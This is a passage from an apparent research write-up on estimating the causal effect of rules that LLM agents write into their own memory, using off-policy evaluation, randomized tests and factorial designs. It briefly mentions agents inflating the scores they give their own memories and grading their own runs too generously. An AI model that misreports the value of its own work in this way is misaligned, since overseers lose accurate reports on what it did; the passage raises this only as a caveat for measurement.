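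Randomizing what the agent saw improved the ranking of memories. The chance that a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one rose from 54% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%. These memories were mostly facts from conversations, and the scores were for single answers. The experiment therefore supports randomizing exposure, but it doesn't test whether a rule's effect on later learning can be recovered.

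The random draw also has to be independent of everything in the loop. The model shouldn't decide when to skip a rule for the experiment, because its decision could depend on how hard the task looks. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) found a similar need for independence when correcting the scores that agents give their own memories. More capable models graded the memories more accurately, but their errors were still correlated with those of the original grades, so these models couldn't reliably identify the overrated memories.

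Switching controllers corresponds to changing the retrieval policy, for example by alternating between a loose and a strict threshold for showing rules. This could be useful with a commercial agent that exposes a few settings but doesn't let the developer randomize single rules. It scales badly, however. With no outside signal, Gustavsson and colleagues show that the number of controller settings must be at least

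$$1 + \frac{\text{number of inputs}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

If the same condition applied to an agent with 30 rules and one outcome per run, separating the rules' effects would take at least 31 retrieval policies. One policy would be enough if it used an independent coin flip for each rule to decide whether to retrieve it in each run.

Knowing the controller corresponds to recording the retrieval law, meaning the formula and settings that decide which rules a run includes. A complete record is not enough by itself. In the example with one setting, knowing that $f$ was 0.6 left all three cases possible. A record becomes much more useful if retrieval is partly random and the log includes the probabilities, because analysts can then reweight old runs.

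The direct method would require no change to the agent, but it needs a correct noise model. Here, that means modeling everything that makes errors persist between runs, including the difficulty of the tasks and the contents of the store. The g-formula has much the same problem when the history is free text.

### Where the analogy breaks down

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) already describes agents in terms of control. It treats the software around a model as the controller of a closed loop, to separate that software's contribution to a benchmark score from the model's. Using identification theory to measure the effect of a self-written rule is a further step, and the theorems above don't automatically carry over to it.

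One obstacle is that a rule is text and has no built-in numeric strength. An experimenter can easily record whether the rule is in the prompt as 1 or 0, and average over many runs to get the probability of showing it. But the same rule can have more influence in one prompt than in another. Asadolahi and colleagues point out that when an agent sees a score next to each memory, an inflated score can make the agent trust a wrong memory more, even if retrieval ignores the scores. An experiment that randomizes whether a rule appears should therefore keep the rule's wording, position and any attached score constant.

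A second obstacle is that agents don't respond in proportion to their inputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* for applying control theory to generative models, but they acknowledge that these models are strongly nonlinear and unlike the systems classical control was built for. A rule may do nothing until a task reaches a certain difficulty, or it may help on its own but add nothing when another rule gives the same advice.

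Retrieval can be nonlinear too. Asadolahi and colleagues analyze retrieval that favors high scores exponentially, with a temperature $T$ that controls how strongly it favors them. If wrong memories score $s$ when they should score 0, their total influence can grow by a factor of up to $e^{s/T}$. With $T$ at 0.25, raising $s$ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases that limit from 2.7 to 7.4.

Nonlinearity is easier to handle in the controller than in the plant. *Closed-loop Identification*, a doctoral thesis, presents a method for approximating the plant even when the controller is unknown and nonlinear. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), the indirect method it studies is consistent only in the linear case. For nonlinear plants, the bias becomes smaller but doesn't disappear. Direct methods may still need the right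 noise model.

A developer can partly check for this by adding a third setting. In our example, $f = 0.4$ should give a sum of −0.6, halfway between the other two. A clearly different result would mean the linear model is wrong, although a result of −0.6 wouldn't prove it right.

The most serious obstacle is that the agent rewrites its own controller. Adaptive control, where the controller adjusts itself as it runs, is a partial precedent. Gustavsson and colleagues remark that the feedback in such systems varies over time in a very subtle way.

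The example was solvable because the controller changed, giving two values of $f$, while the plant stayed the same. When an agent keeps writing rules, the plant changes too. A new rule can alter $f$ by changing when retrieval shows the test-suite rule. It can also alter $a$ and $b$ by changing how the agent works and what the test-suite rule adds. After 50 new rules, a developer may have 50 equations, each with its own unknowns.

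Freezing the store avoids this problem, but only for effects within one snapshot. The stream effect includes changes to $a$, $b$ and $f$, so a developer who compares whole streams doesn't have to estimate them separately.

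## When can old runs be used to judge a different set of rules?

After a few months of use, an agent may have thousands of logged runs. A developer would like to use them, without running the agent again, to estimate how it would have done if retrieval had always shown the test-suite rule, or had shown it only on hard tasks. Each of these alternatives is a policy, which here means the probability that the agent sees the rule in each kind of run. Off-policy evaluation uses runs logged under one policy to estimate the average outcome under another.

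A developer can use old runs to judge a different set of rules if chance played a part in which runs had each rule. The log then contains comparable runs with and without a given rule, and the developer can reweight them to estimate how the agent would do under the different set. Replaying the old runs wouldn't work, because nobody knows what the agent would have done in them if its prompt had been different. Replay does work for an image classifier, which can be tested by running it on old labeled images (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*).

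### Reweighting single runs

Let $X$ be what is known before a run starts, such as the difficulty of the task and the contents of the store. Let $p(z \mid X)$ be the probability that the logged policy made choice $z$ (1 for showing the rule, 0 for leaving it out), and let $q(z \mid X)$ be the same probability under the new policy. Then for runs of a given kind,

$$\sum_z q(z \mid X)\,E[Y(z) \mid X] = \sum_z p(z \mid X)\,\frac{q(z \mid X)}{p(z \mid X)}\,E[Y(z) \mid X] = E_p\!\left[\frac{q(Z \mid X)}{p(Z \mid X)}\,Y \;\middle|\; X\right]$$

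The left side is the pass rate under the new policy. The middle multiplies and divides by $p$. The right side is an average over logged runs in which each outcome has the weight $w = q/p$. The last step is valid if, among runs with the same $X$, chance alone decided which ones had the rule. The estimate is then

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i$$

This is importance weighting, also called inverse propensity scoring. The developer doesn't need to model how the agent or the grader behaves, because both are the same under either policy and cancel out of the ratio.

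Suppose retrieval shows the test-suite rule with probability 0.2 on easy tasks and 0.8 on hard ones, and a log contains ten runs. The policy being evaluated is "always show the rule", so $q$ is 1 for showing it and 0 for leaving it out.

| Task | Rule | Runs | Passed | Probability of that choice | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Shown | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Easy | Absent | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
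| Hard | Shown | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Hard | Absent | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The estimate is (2 × 5 + 2 × 1.25) / 10 = 1.25, or a pass rate of 125%. It is too high because retrieval happened to show the rule in two of the five easy runs, when one was expected. Each of the two counts as five runs, so the log appears to contain ten easy runs instead of five. Such errors cancel out on average. In the 200 runs from the first section, where the counts match the propensities exactly, the same weights give the true values of 65% for always showing the rule and 60% for never showing it. The plain comparison gave 53% and 72%.

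### Reducing the noise

The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the ten runs this is 12.5 / 15, or 83%. The result always falls within the range of the outcomes. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015), the estimate is slightly biased but varies less than the unnormalized one, and the bias vanishes as the log grows.

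It's still based on very little data. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 15² / 56.25 = 4 for the ten runs and 64 for the 200 runs, although 100 of those 200 had the rule. A pass rate estimated from 64 runs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point effect we are looking for.

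Self-normalizing can also hide missing data, as Bottou and colleagues warn. Suppose retrieval never showed the rule on easy tasks. The only usable runs are then the 80 hard ones with the rule. Of these, 36 passed, so the self-normalized estimate for "always show" is 45%, which is the pass rate on hard tasks alone. The average weight should be close to 1, but here it is 80 × 1.25 / 200 = 0.5, which shows that half of what the new policy would do is missing from the log.

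Bottou and colleagues turn this check into a bound. They set a run's weight to zero if it exceeds a chosen limit, then calculate the result twice, assuming the missing share went as badly as possible and as well as possible. In the example, the runs with data contribute 22.5 percentage points and the missing half could add anything from 0 to 50, so the pass rate is between 22.5% and 72.5%. If this range is wide, the developer has to change which runs have the rule, because collecting more runs under the same policy won't narrow it.

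### Combining weights with a prediction

Another approach, called the direct method, is to fit a model $\hat{m}(X, z)$ that predicts the pass rate for each kind of run with and without the rule, and then average its predictions under the new policy. This produces smooth estimates, but if the model is wrong, the estimates will be wrong too, and more data won't correct them.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weights to correct it. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, took the idea from statistics and applied it to policies that make one choice at a time:

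$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_z q(z \mid X_i)\,\hat{m}(X_i, z) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i, Z_i)\big)\right]$$

The corrections average out to zero if the model is accurate, even when the weights are wrong, and they remove the model's error on average if the weights are right. The table applies this method to the 200 runs, where the true result of always showing the rule is 65%. The accurate model predicts 85% on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones, and the poor model predicts 50% on both.

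| Estimator | Correct propensities (0.2 and 0.8) | Wrong propensities (0.5 for every run) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 65% | 53% |
| Accurate model only | 65% | 65% |
| Poor model only | 50% | 50% |
| Doubly robust, accurate model | 65% | 65% |
| Doubly robust, poor model | 65% | 53% |

The estimator gives no protection when both parts are wrong, and Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) say in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that this happens quite often in practice. They add that the logged policy is usually much easier to model than the outcomes, and that a system can remove the problem by recording its own probabilities. The outcome model then can't introduce bias and is used only to reduce noise, provided it is fitted on different runs from the ones it helps to evaluate. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the log into parts, evaluate each part with a model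 fitted on the others, and average the results.

None of these methods corrects for an agent that grades its own runs too generously when it sees the rule.

### Where the random choice happens

An agent's behavior can be random at several points, and each one gives a different kind of weight.

**Token probabilities.** A language model picks each token, or word fragment, at random from a probability distribution. A developer could therefore weight each old run by how likely its text would have been with the rule in the prompt, divided by how likely it was without the rule. In principle this works even for a rule that no run ever had, but in practice the weights are useless for long runs. If the rule changes the model's choices so little that each token lowers the effective sample size by only 1%, then after 2,000 tokens, about 540 million old runs would provide as much information as one run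 made with the rule. The calculation also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

**Retrieval choices.** When runs differ in whether retrieval included a rule, each run's weight is a single ratio, however long the run, because it depends only on the probability of that choice. The weights grow again if the developer wants to judge a whole set of rules. If a program includes or excludes each of 30 rules by an independent coin flip, any particular combination of choices appears in about one run in a billion. For just three of those rules, a particular combination appears in one run in eight. Old runs are therefore much better for judging a few changes than for judging a completely different store.

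If a program picks at random between two saved snapshots of the store before each run, the developer can compare those two versions but can't learn about a third. Usually one version replaces another on a certain date, so there is no overlap.

It often helps to calculate weights at the last point that the whole effect must pass through. Suppose retrieval adds random noise to its similarity scores. Many noise values result in the same set of rules, and the agent sees only the rules. Weights based on the probability of that set therefore vary less than weights based on the noise. Bottou and colleagues used this method for advertisements on search pages, and it clearly widened the range of settings they could evaluate.

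If a deterministic retriever always picks the most similar rules, $p$ is 1 for the rules it picked and 0 for all others, so reweighting the log can only evaluate policies that make the same choices. Randomizing the contents of the store doesn't help if retrieval never picks the rule in question, as Behnam and Wang found with stored memories.

Retrieving more memories doesn't solve this. In one deployed memory system that Behnam and Wang tested, stores held 291 memories on average, and some of the memories needed to answer questions never reached the model. The system would have had to retrieve 138 memories at a time to recover half of these missing memories, and 286 to recover 90%.

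Weighting by retrieval choices cannot estimate the effect of a rule that has not appeared in any run, such as one the agent wrote today. The doubly robust estimator still returns a number, but it is only the outcome model's prediction, since there are no runs with the rule to correct it. The prediction could be reasonable if the log contains similar rules, but it then relies on the assumption that similar wording has similar effects. The alternative is to run the agent with the rule.

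Even a well-supported estimate applies only to tasks like the ones in the log. Behnam and Wang estimated how useful each memory was on one set of questions and compared this with how much it contributed on other questions from the same conversations. None of their methods for averaging over the first set produced a correlation above 0.10. A rule about testing should carry over better than a fact from a conversation, which is needed for only a few questions. But a very specific rule may carry over about as poorly as a fact.

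### A large test, without the feedback

Bottou and colleagues worked on the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing, and their paper became a founding paper on these methods for systems that learn from data they help produce. The advertisements such a system shows affect which ones users click, and the system then learns from those clicks.

One setting controls the minimum score that an advertisement needs to appear above the search results. The researchers multiplied it by a random number for each page, with an average of 1 and 95% of values between 0.52 and 1.74. From 22 million pages collected over five weeks, they estimated how many advertisements and clicks, and how much revenue, other minimums would have produced. They also ran the system on a second group of pages with the minimum about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomization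 slightly increased the number of advertisements above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates became very uncertain for settings outside the range that the random numbers covered.

This success depended on leaving out the feedback. The estimates describe what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", such as users learning to ignore advertisements after seeing too many bad ones. Bottou and colleagues call this an isolation assumption, meaning in effect that pages do not interfere with each other. They chose the setting for each page separately, regardless of the user, to fit this assumption. For an agent, the equivalent is estimating the exposure effect.

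"Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems" describes two ways to account for how users and advertisers react to a change. The first treats all the pages in a user's session as a single unit, which is feasible for thirty minutes but not for several weeks. The second assumes that advertisers have settled on the bids that suit them best, and calculates how a tiny change in the system would shift those bids. An agent's developer could use the second approach to ask what would happen if retrieval showed a rule slightly more often and the store had time to settle. But a store that only gains rules may never settle, and the method doesn't cover large changes such as removing a rule.

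### One turn at a time

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these estimators to a health coach built on a language model. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know whether the coach should use tools, such as web search or code, more or less often. The logs didn't contain the probabilities of the coach's choices, so they trained a classifier to estimate them. They used the self-normalized estimator for whether the tools worked and a doubly robust one for user satisfaction.

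Always using a tool got the highest overall score, 0.304, against 0.044 for never using one, but their 95% intervals overlap (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198). The order also reverses when the score is the simple sum of tool success and engagement, with 0.229 for always using a tool and 0.328 for never using one.

The study reports that heavy tool use harmed users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But it divided seven users into four groups, so at least one group had at most one member. The result is a reason to look for such differences in a larger study, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

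Another weakness is that the propensities were estimated by a classifier, whose probabilities for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would not have been enough if the coach chose tools based on information missing from the classifier's inputs. The same problem arises with a deterministic retriever. A classifier may give hard tasks an 80% chance of getting the test-suite rule when the wording of each task completely determines whether it gets the rule. If that wording is also related to how likely the agent is to break other modules, weighting by the 80% estimate wrongly treats the rule as randomly assigned among hard tasks and leaves the confounding in place.

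Ozolcer and Bae interpret their results as estimates for single turns, given the conversation so far, not as estimates of the value of following a policy through a whole conversation. If the coach had always used tools, later turns would have started from different conversations.

### What happens over a stream

To estimate the effect of a policy on a whole stream, the weights have to account for every choice that shaped it. The weight at run $t$ is the product of the ratios up to that point:

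$$W_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{q(Z_s \mid X_s)}{p(Z_s \mid X_s)}$$

Suppose the program showed the test-suite rule with probability 1/2 in each of a stream's 10 runs, and the developer wants to evaluate "always show it". On average, only 1 stream in 1,024 matches. A matching stream gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and all others get zero. With 1,000 logged streams, there is a 38% chance that none match. To expect 100 matches, the developer would need 102,400 streams, or more than a million runs. If each stream had 200 runs, the developer could not collect enough streams.

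Weighting each run's outcome by the choices up to that run is more efficient than weighting it by the choices in the whole stream. Half of the streams can then contribute to the estimate for the first run, and a quarter to the estimate for the second. But only 1 in 1,024 can contribute to the estimate for the tenth, and a rule's effect on learning would appear in the later runs.

A smaller change in policy is easier to evaluate. If the developer wants to evaluate showing the rule 60% of the time instead of 50%, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and each run reduces the effective sample size by only about 4%. A thousand streams then have an effective sample size of about 680 if they have 10 runs each, 140 if they have 50 runs, and less than one if they have 200.

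Giving each run a weight of 2 and ignoring the earlier choices correctly estimates the effect of showing the rule in a single run, with a store that grew under the old policy. It doesn't estimate the stream effect, because it leaves out how the rule would have changed the store.

Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences. Let $h_t$ be the history before run $t$, let $\hat{Q}(h_t, z)$ be a model's prediction of the total number of passes from run $t$ onward after choice $z$, and let $\hat{V}(h_t)$ be the average of that prediction under the new policy. Working backward from the last run,

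$$\hat{G}_t = \hat{V}(h_t) + w_t\left(Y_t + \hat{G}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(h_t, Z_t)\right)$$

where $w_t$ is the ratio for run $t$ alone and $\hat{G}$ is zero after the last run. The average of $\hat{G}_1$ over the logged streams is the estimate. In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill within 100 steps, this was more accurate than weighting alone.

However, a good model removes only the noise from the logged policy's random choices. The product of the earlier ratios still multiplies the noise from other chance events. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this when the whole history can matter. An agent with a growing store of free text is close to that worst case. Any method that does better has to assume that some of the history can be ignored.

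### Assumptions that shrink the weights

One option is to weight each run by the situation it starts from, not by the whole sequence of earlier choices. Suppose the past matters only through whether the store contains the better method from earlier, which is to run the relevant tests after every edit. By run 10, 60% of logged streams have it, but only 30% would if the program always showed the test-suite rule. A run that starts with the better method and shows the test-suite rule has a weight of (0.3 / 0.6) × (1 / 0.5) = 1. A run that starts without it and shows the rule has a weight of (0.7 / 0.4) × (1 / 0.5) = 3.5. The largest weight is therefore 3.5, far below 1,024.

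Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, developed a version of these marginalized weights for systems that run indefinitely. It uses only data from the old policy to estimate how often each policy would visit each state in the long run. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines these weights with a model of future outcomes, so the estimate is accurate if either the weights or the model is accurate.

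The added assumption is that the chosen summary of the past contains everything that affects both later outcomes and later changes to the store. In our example, two stores with the better method would have to be interchangeable whatever other rules they contain. The developer also has to estimate the 30%, which comes from a policy that was never in use. The long-run version also assumes that the system settles into a stable pattern, which a store that keeps growing doesn't do.

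The other option is to build a model of the environment from the logs and run the new policy inside it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that shop online, answer questions or carry out tasks in text-based simulations. Its system, ADWM, turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. The agent under evaluation picks an action, and a diffusion model generates the next observation in the same form by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The agent then picks its next action. Other parts of the system predict the reward and when the run ends. The estimate is the average reward over many simulated runs.

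The system generates each observation as a whole, so errors don't build up within it as they do when a model writes it token by token. At each step, the evaluated agent's probabilities also steer the simulation toward situations that fit the agent's behavior. Errors can still build up from one step to the next, and the paper gives no bound on them.

Liu and colleagues compared ADWM with older estimators, computing weights from token probabilities for those that needed them. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the benchmark. Over six comparisons, the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.82 for ADWM, 0.48 for self-normalized weighting, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for plain weighting. They attribute even the 0.48 partly to ties caused by rounding errors.

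The test was easier than detecting a 5-point effect, as a developer might need to do. Most comparisons ranked five versions of one agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. With only five versions, the uncertainty was also large, and one 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues checked only the rankings, not whether the estimated scores were right. ADWM also simulates single runs, so to estimate a stream effect, a model would also have to predict which rules the writer produces, unless the developer called the real writer.

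### Giving old runs to a new memory system

Many benchmarks for agent memory give every memory system the same recorded conversations and test what it remembers, without using weights or models. *AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In its environment, simulated users reveal facts about themselves as they talk to an assistant, which later answers questions that depend on those facts. Each assistant held its own conversations in the on-policy test and built its memory from GPT-4.1's conversations in the off-policy test.

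Nine of ten memory setups changed rank between the on-policy and off-policy tests. The setup that scored highest on-policy (0.291, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect memory) came fourth off-policy, with 0.253. Only two of eight language models without a separate memory system changed rank. Cheng and colleagues conclude that off-policy tests are especially misleading for memory systems, because what such a system stores depends on the conversations it has.

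The scores support a weaker conclusion, that recorded conversations are a poor basis for choosing between setups whose scores differ by only a few hundredths. Scores changed by an average of 0.014 for the memory setups and 0.018 for the plain models, so the memory setups were not more sensitive. They changed rank more often because their scores were closer together. The comparison covers 20 simulated users and has no margins of error, so some of the rank changes could be due to chance.

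For self-written rules, the mismatch could well be larger. A developer might test a new writer by giving it the old agent's runs and checking the rules it writes. If the old agent already followed the test-suite rule, those runs contain few broken modules, so the new writer has little reason to write a rule about them. In its own stream, the new writer would start without that rule and see such failures from the beginning.

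## How can rules be switched on and off at random?

In most logs, rules were not assigned to runs at random. A developer who can run the agent again can flip a coin before each run to decide whether a rule is on. The simplest way to do this is a frozen test, in which the agent reads from a fixed snapshot of its store and writes nothing back. This test measures the exposure effect with one particular set of other rules in place.

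### The frozen test, step by step

To test the rule "run the full test suite before submitting", a developer would do the following:

1. Save a copy of the store, and fix the model version, settings, tools and step limit.
2. Choose tasks that played no part in writing or selecting the rule, and restore each project to the same starting state before every run.
3. Before each run, have a program outside the agent decide at random whether the prompt includes the rule. Save the draw and its probability before the run starts.
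4. Build the prompt. If the draw leaves the rule out, put replacement text in its place.
5. Run the agent with writing switched off, and delete anything it leaves behind, including notes in the project's own files.
6. Grade the result with a grader that doesn't know the draw.
7. Subtract the pass rate of the runs assigned no rule from the pass rate of the runs assigned the rule.

The last step uses the group each run was randomly assigned to, even if the agent read the rule and skipped the tests. Dropping those runs would undo the randomization, because the agent may skip tests mostly on large, difficult projects. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends removing tasks that can't show an effect, such as one on which an agent took 41 turns without calling the tool under test. This is safe if the developer finds such tasks in separate pilot runs and removes them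 from both groups, but the result then applies only to the kinds of task that remain.

The developer also has to choose which runs to randomize. If the program randomly shows or withholds the rule only after retrieval has picked it, the test measures the rule's effect in runs where the agent would normally see it. To test whether the agent should see the rule more widely, the developer can have the program force it into randomly chosen runs of every kind.

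In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plays the card game Slay the Spire 2 and gets a new prompt for every decision. The program fills five separate slots in the prompt, including one for summaries of past games and one for strategic advice, and leaves out the transcript of earlier decisions. This makes the agent easier to test than some others, because an experimenter can empty one slot and leave the rest unchanged.

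### Ruling out other explanations

Removing a rule also shortens the prompt, so experimenters usually replace it with a placebo, text unrelated to the outcome that has the same number of tokens and sits in the same position. For the test-suite rule, the placebo could be an instruction about how to word commit messages.

However, even a placebo text might affect the agent. Jarmak cites a 2023 study of 53 mostly simple tasks in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, shifted accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points. The models tested are old, but it's still sensible to write several placebos and several wordings of the rule, and to pick among them at random.

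A placebo also mustn't contain useful advice. In one arm of their experiment, Cheng and colleagues replaced strategy guides written by people with guides produced by filling in templates, and the agent won six of ten games with either set. Both sets contain real advice, so the tie doesn't show that the content is irrelevant.

A rule that an agent wrote after a failure may also change its behavior just by reminding it of the failure. Nakayashiki's experiment on unlucky failures left this possibility open. A suitable control is a note of equal length that reports the event but recommends nothing, such as "in an earlier run, a patch broke an unrelated module". The difference between the agent's behavior with the rule and with the note is the effect of the advice.

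Memory systems often make extra model calls too, so an agent may do better simply because it had more computation. If each attempt independently passes 60% of the time, at least one of two attempts passes 84% of the time. Jarmak therefore recommends adding an arm that just retries once after a failure. The signal to retry has to be available to the deployed agent, such as a compiler error, and can't come from the benchmark's hidden answers.

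Computation that the rule itself causes is part of the rule's effect, so it should not be removed. The test-suite rule, for example, works by making the agent run the tests. Both arms should have the same limits on steps and tokens, and the developer should report how many each arm used alongside the pass rate.

### No memory, the past run or the rule

Even a rule that beats a placebo may help no more than the raw record of the run it came from. Jarmak recommends testing this with three arms: an agent with no memory, an agent given the raw record, and an agent given the distilled rule. The difference between the first two arms measures the value of past experience, and the difference between the last two measures what the writer added or lost in distilling the record.

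All three arms must use the same tasks, and the main comparison should include only tasks for which the memory contains something relevant. The writer also mustn't see the benchmark's answers, because it could copy them into the rule.

*AdaMEM* (2026) compares two of these arms on simulated household tasks. The agent succeeded 59.3% of the time when given raw records of similar past experience at each step, and 65.5% when a model first turned those records into a strategy for the current situation. But writing the strategy took an extra model call and raised token use from 3,800 to 6,000 per step, so some of the 6.2-point gain may come from the extra computation. The system also writes a new strategy at every step, whereas a stored rule has to suit tasks that its writer never saw.

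### How many runs a test needs

If the pass rate is $p_0$ without the rule and $p_1$ with it, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% when the rule does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. With a starting pass rate of 60%, the developer needs about 1,470 runs per arm to detect a 5-point gain and 353 to detect a 10-point gain.

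Most experiments on agents are much smaller. In a frozen test by Cheng and colleagues, the card-playing agent won three of ten games with both memory slots empty and six of ten with strategic advice. The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.37), and they call it directional. Even if the advice truly doubled the win rate from 30% to 60%, a test with ten games per arm would reach significance only about 12% of the time. Reaching significance 80% of the time would take about 40 games per arm, and a typical game lasts 80 minutes.

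Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number. With one run of each version on each of $n$ tasks, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_0^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)}{n}$$

where $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of the outcomes with and without the rule. If both versions tend to pass easy tasks and fail hard ones, the covariance is positive and the variance shrinks. Suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 80% without the rule and half have 40%, and the rule adds 5 points to each. Pairing then lowers the requirement from 1,470 runs per arm to about 1,220. If the two rates are 95% and 25%, it falls to about 700.

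This works only if both versions face the same task. Jarmak describes an experiment plan in which one arm modified the code repository before the agent saw it, so the pairing was invalid even though the tasks had the same names in both arms.

A developer with fewer than 1,220 tasks can run each one several times. In the 80% and 40% example, about nine runs per task in each arm would be enough with 134 tasks. Repeating runs is worthwhile even with enough tasks, because an agent's results vary when nothing has changed. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 coding-agent runs in which benchmark scores from a single pass differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass the researchers used.

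Repeated runs can't fully replace additional tasks, though, because the rule may help more on some tasks than on others. If its effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, a 20-task test estimates the average effect on tasks of this kind with a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however often the agent repeats them. An average effect of 5 points would still be hard to detect.

### Testing many rules with the same runs

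Testing 30 rules one at a time, with 1,470 runs per arm, would take 88,200 runs. A factorial design needs far fewer because every run counts in all 30 comparisons. Before each run, the program switches each rule on or off with a separate coin flip, so the run falls on the "with" side for about half of the rules and on the "without" side for the rest. About 2,940 runs in total give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect for any particular rule.

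This design measures each rule's average effect when a random half of the other rules are present. If either of two duplicate rules adds 5 points on its own, each will appear to add 2.5, because the other is already present in half the runs. The developer can stay closer to the real store by including each rule with probability 90%, but detecting a 5-point effect then takes about 8,300 runs because so few runs lack any given rule. With 30 comparisons at the 5% level, one or two useless rules will look significant on average, so rules that appear to help or hurt need a second test.

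A factorial design can also show whether two rules depend on each other. If $\bar{Y}_{ab}$ is the pass rate with rule A present or absent ($a$ = 1 or 0) and rule B present or absent ($b$ = 1 or 0), their interaction is

$$(\bar{Y}_{11} - \bar{Y}_{01}) - (\bar{Y}_{10} - \bar{Y}_{00})$$

The interaction between rules A and B is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. The estimate combines four noisy averages, each from a quarter of the runs. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes nearly 12,000 runs, about four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size.

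### A two-by-two test of a manual and a memory

*RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) used a two-factor factorial design on 134 simulated household tasks. One factor is a human-written manual of rules about how the environment works, such as that heating an object leaves it in the agent's hand. The other is a memory of 233 entries, 157 of them lessons from failed actions, that the agent collected on separate training tasks. The self-written rules are therefore in the memory, although the paper uses "rules" to mean the manual.

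The researchers froze the memory before testing and ran the small, old model Llama 3.1 8B once on every task in each condition.

| | Without manual | With manual | Gain from manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 48 of 134 (35.8%) | 68 of 134 (50.7%) | 14.9 points |
| With memory | 55 of 134 (41.0%) | 80 of 134 (59.7%) | 18.7 points |
| Gain from memory | 5.2 points | 9.0 points | |

The evidence for the manual is fairly strong. With the manual alone, the agent solved 36 tasks that it failed without the manual, and failed 16 that it solved without the manual. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two conditions disagree, gives p = 0.008. However, the full system adds 800 to 1,200 tokens to the prompt at each step, and no condition had filler text of the same length.

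Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the manual and the memory probably reinforce each other, because the gain from using both exceeded the sum of their separate gains. This interaction is only 3.7 points, or five tasks. Treating the four conditions as independent gives a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the data are compatible with an interaction anywhere from −13 to +20 points. They report no test of it.

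Only the combined condition includes a procedure that removes memory entries that contradict the manual and adds warnings to doubtful ones. When the researchers switched this procedure off, the agent solved 64 tasks, fewer than with the manual alone, and the interaction became −8.2 points. The advantage of combining the manual with memory may therefore depend on this procedure.

Results also varied widely by kind of task, which the average doesn't show. With the memory alone, the agent solved 17 of 24 tasks that involved putting an object somewhere, up from 8, but only 2 of 18 that involved examining an object under a lamp, down from 10. The agent had the manual while it collected the memory, so the memory-only condition doesn't show how well an agent would do with lessons it had written without a manual.

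### Causal Memory Policy

The Causal Memory Policy of Behnam and Wang randomizes what reaches the prompt, because randomly adding a rule to the memory store or removing it has no effect when retrieval wouldn't have picked that rule anyway. The policy's mathematics applies to rules as well as to other memories.

The policy builds on the equation for the store effect, here written for a single question $q$. Let $U(m \mid q)$ be the effect of having memory $m$ in the store, let $R$ be the set of memories that reach the prompt, and let $U_R(m \mid q)$ be the effect of having $m$ in that set. Then

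$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q)\; U_R(m \mid q)$$

The prompt always holds the same number of memories, so when $m$ is absent, the next-ranked memory takes its place. $U_R$ therefore measures the value of $m$ relative to that replacement, which is the right comparison for deleting an item from a store that always fills the same number of slots.

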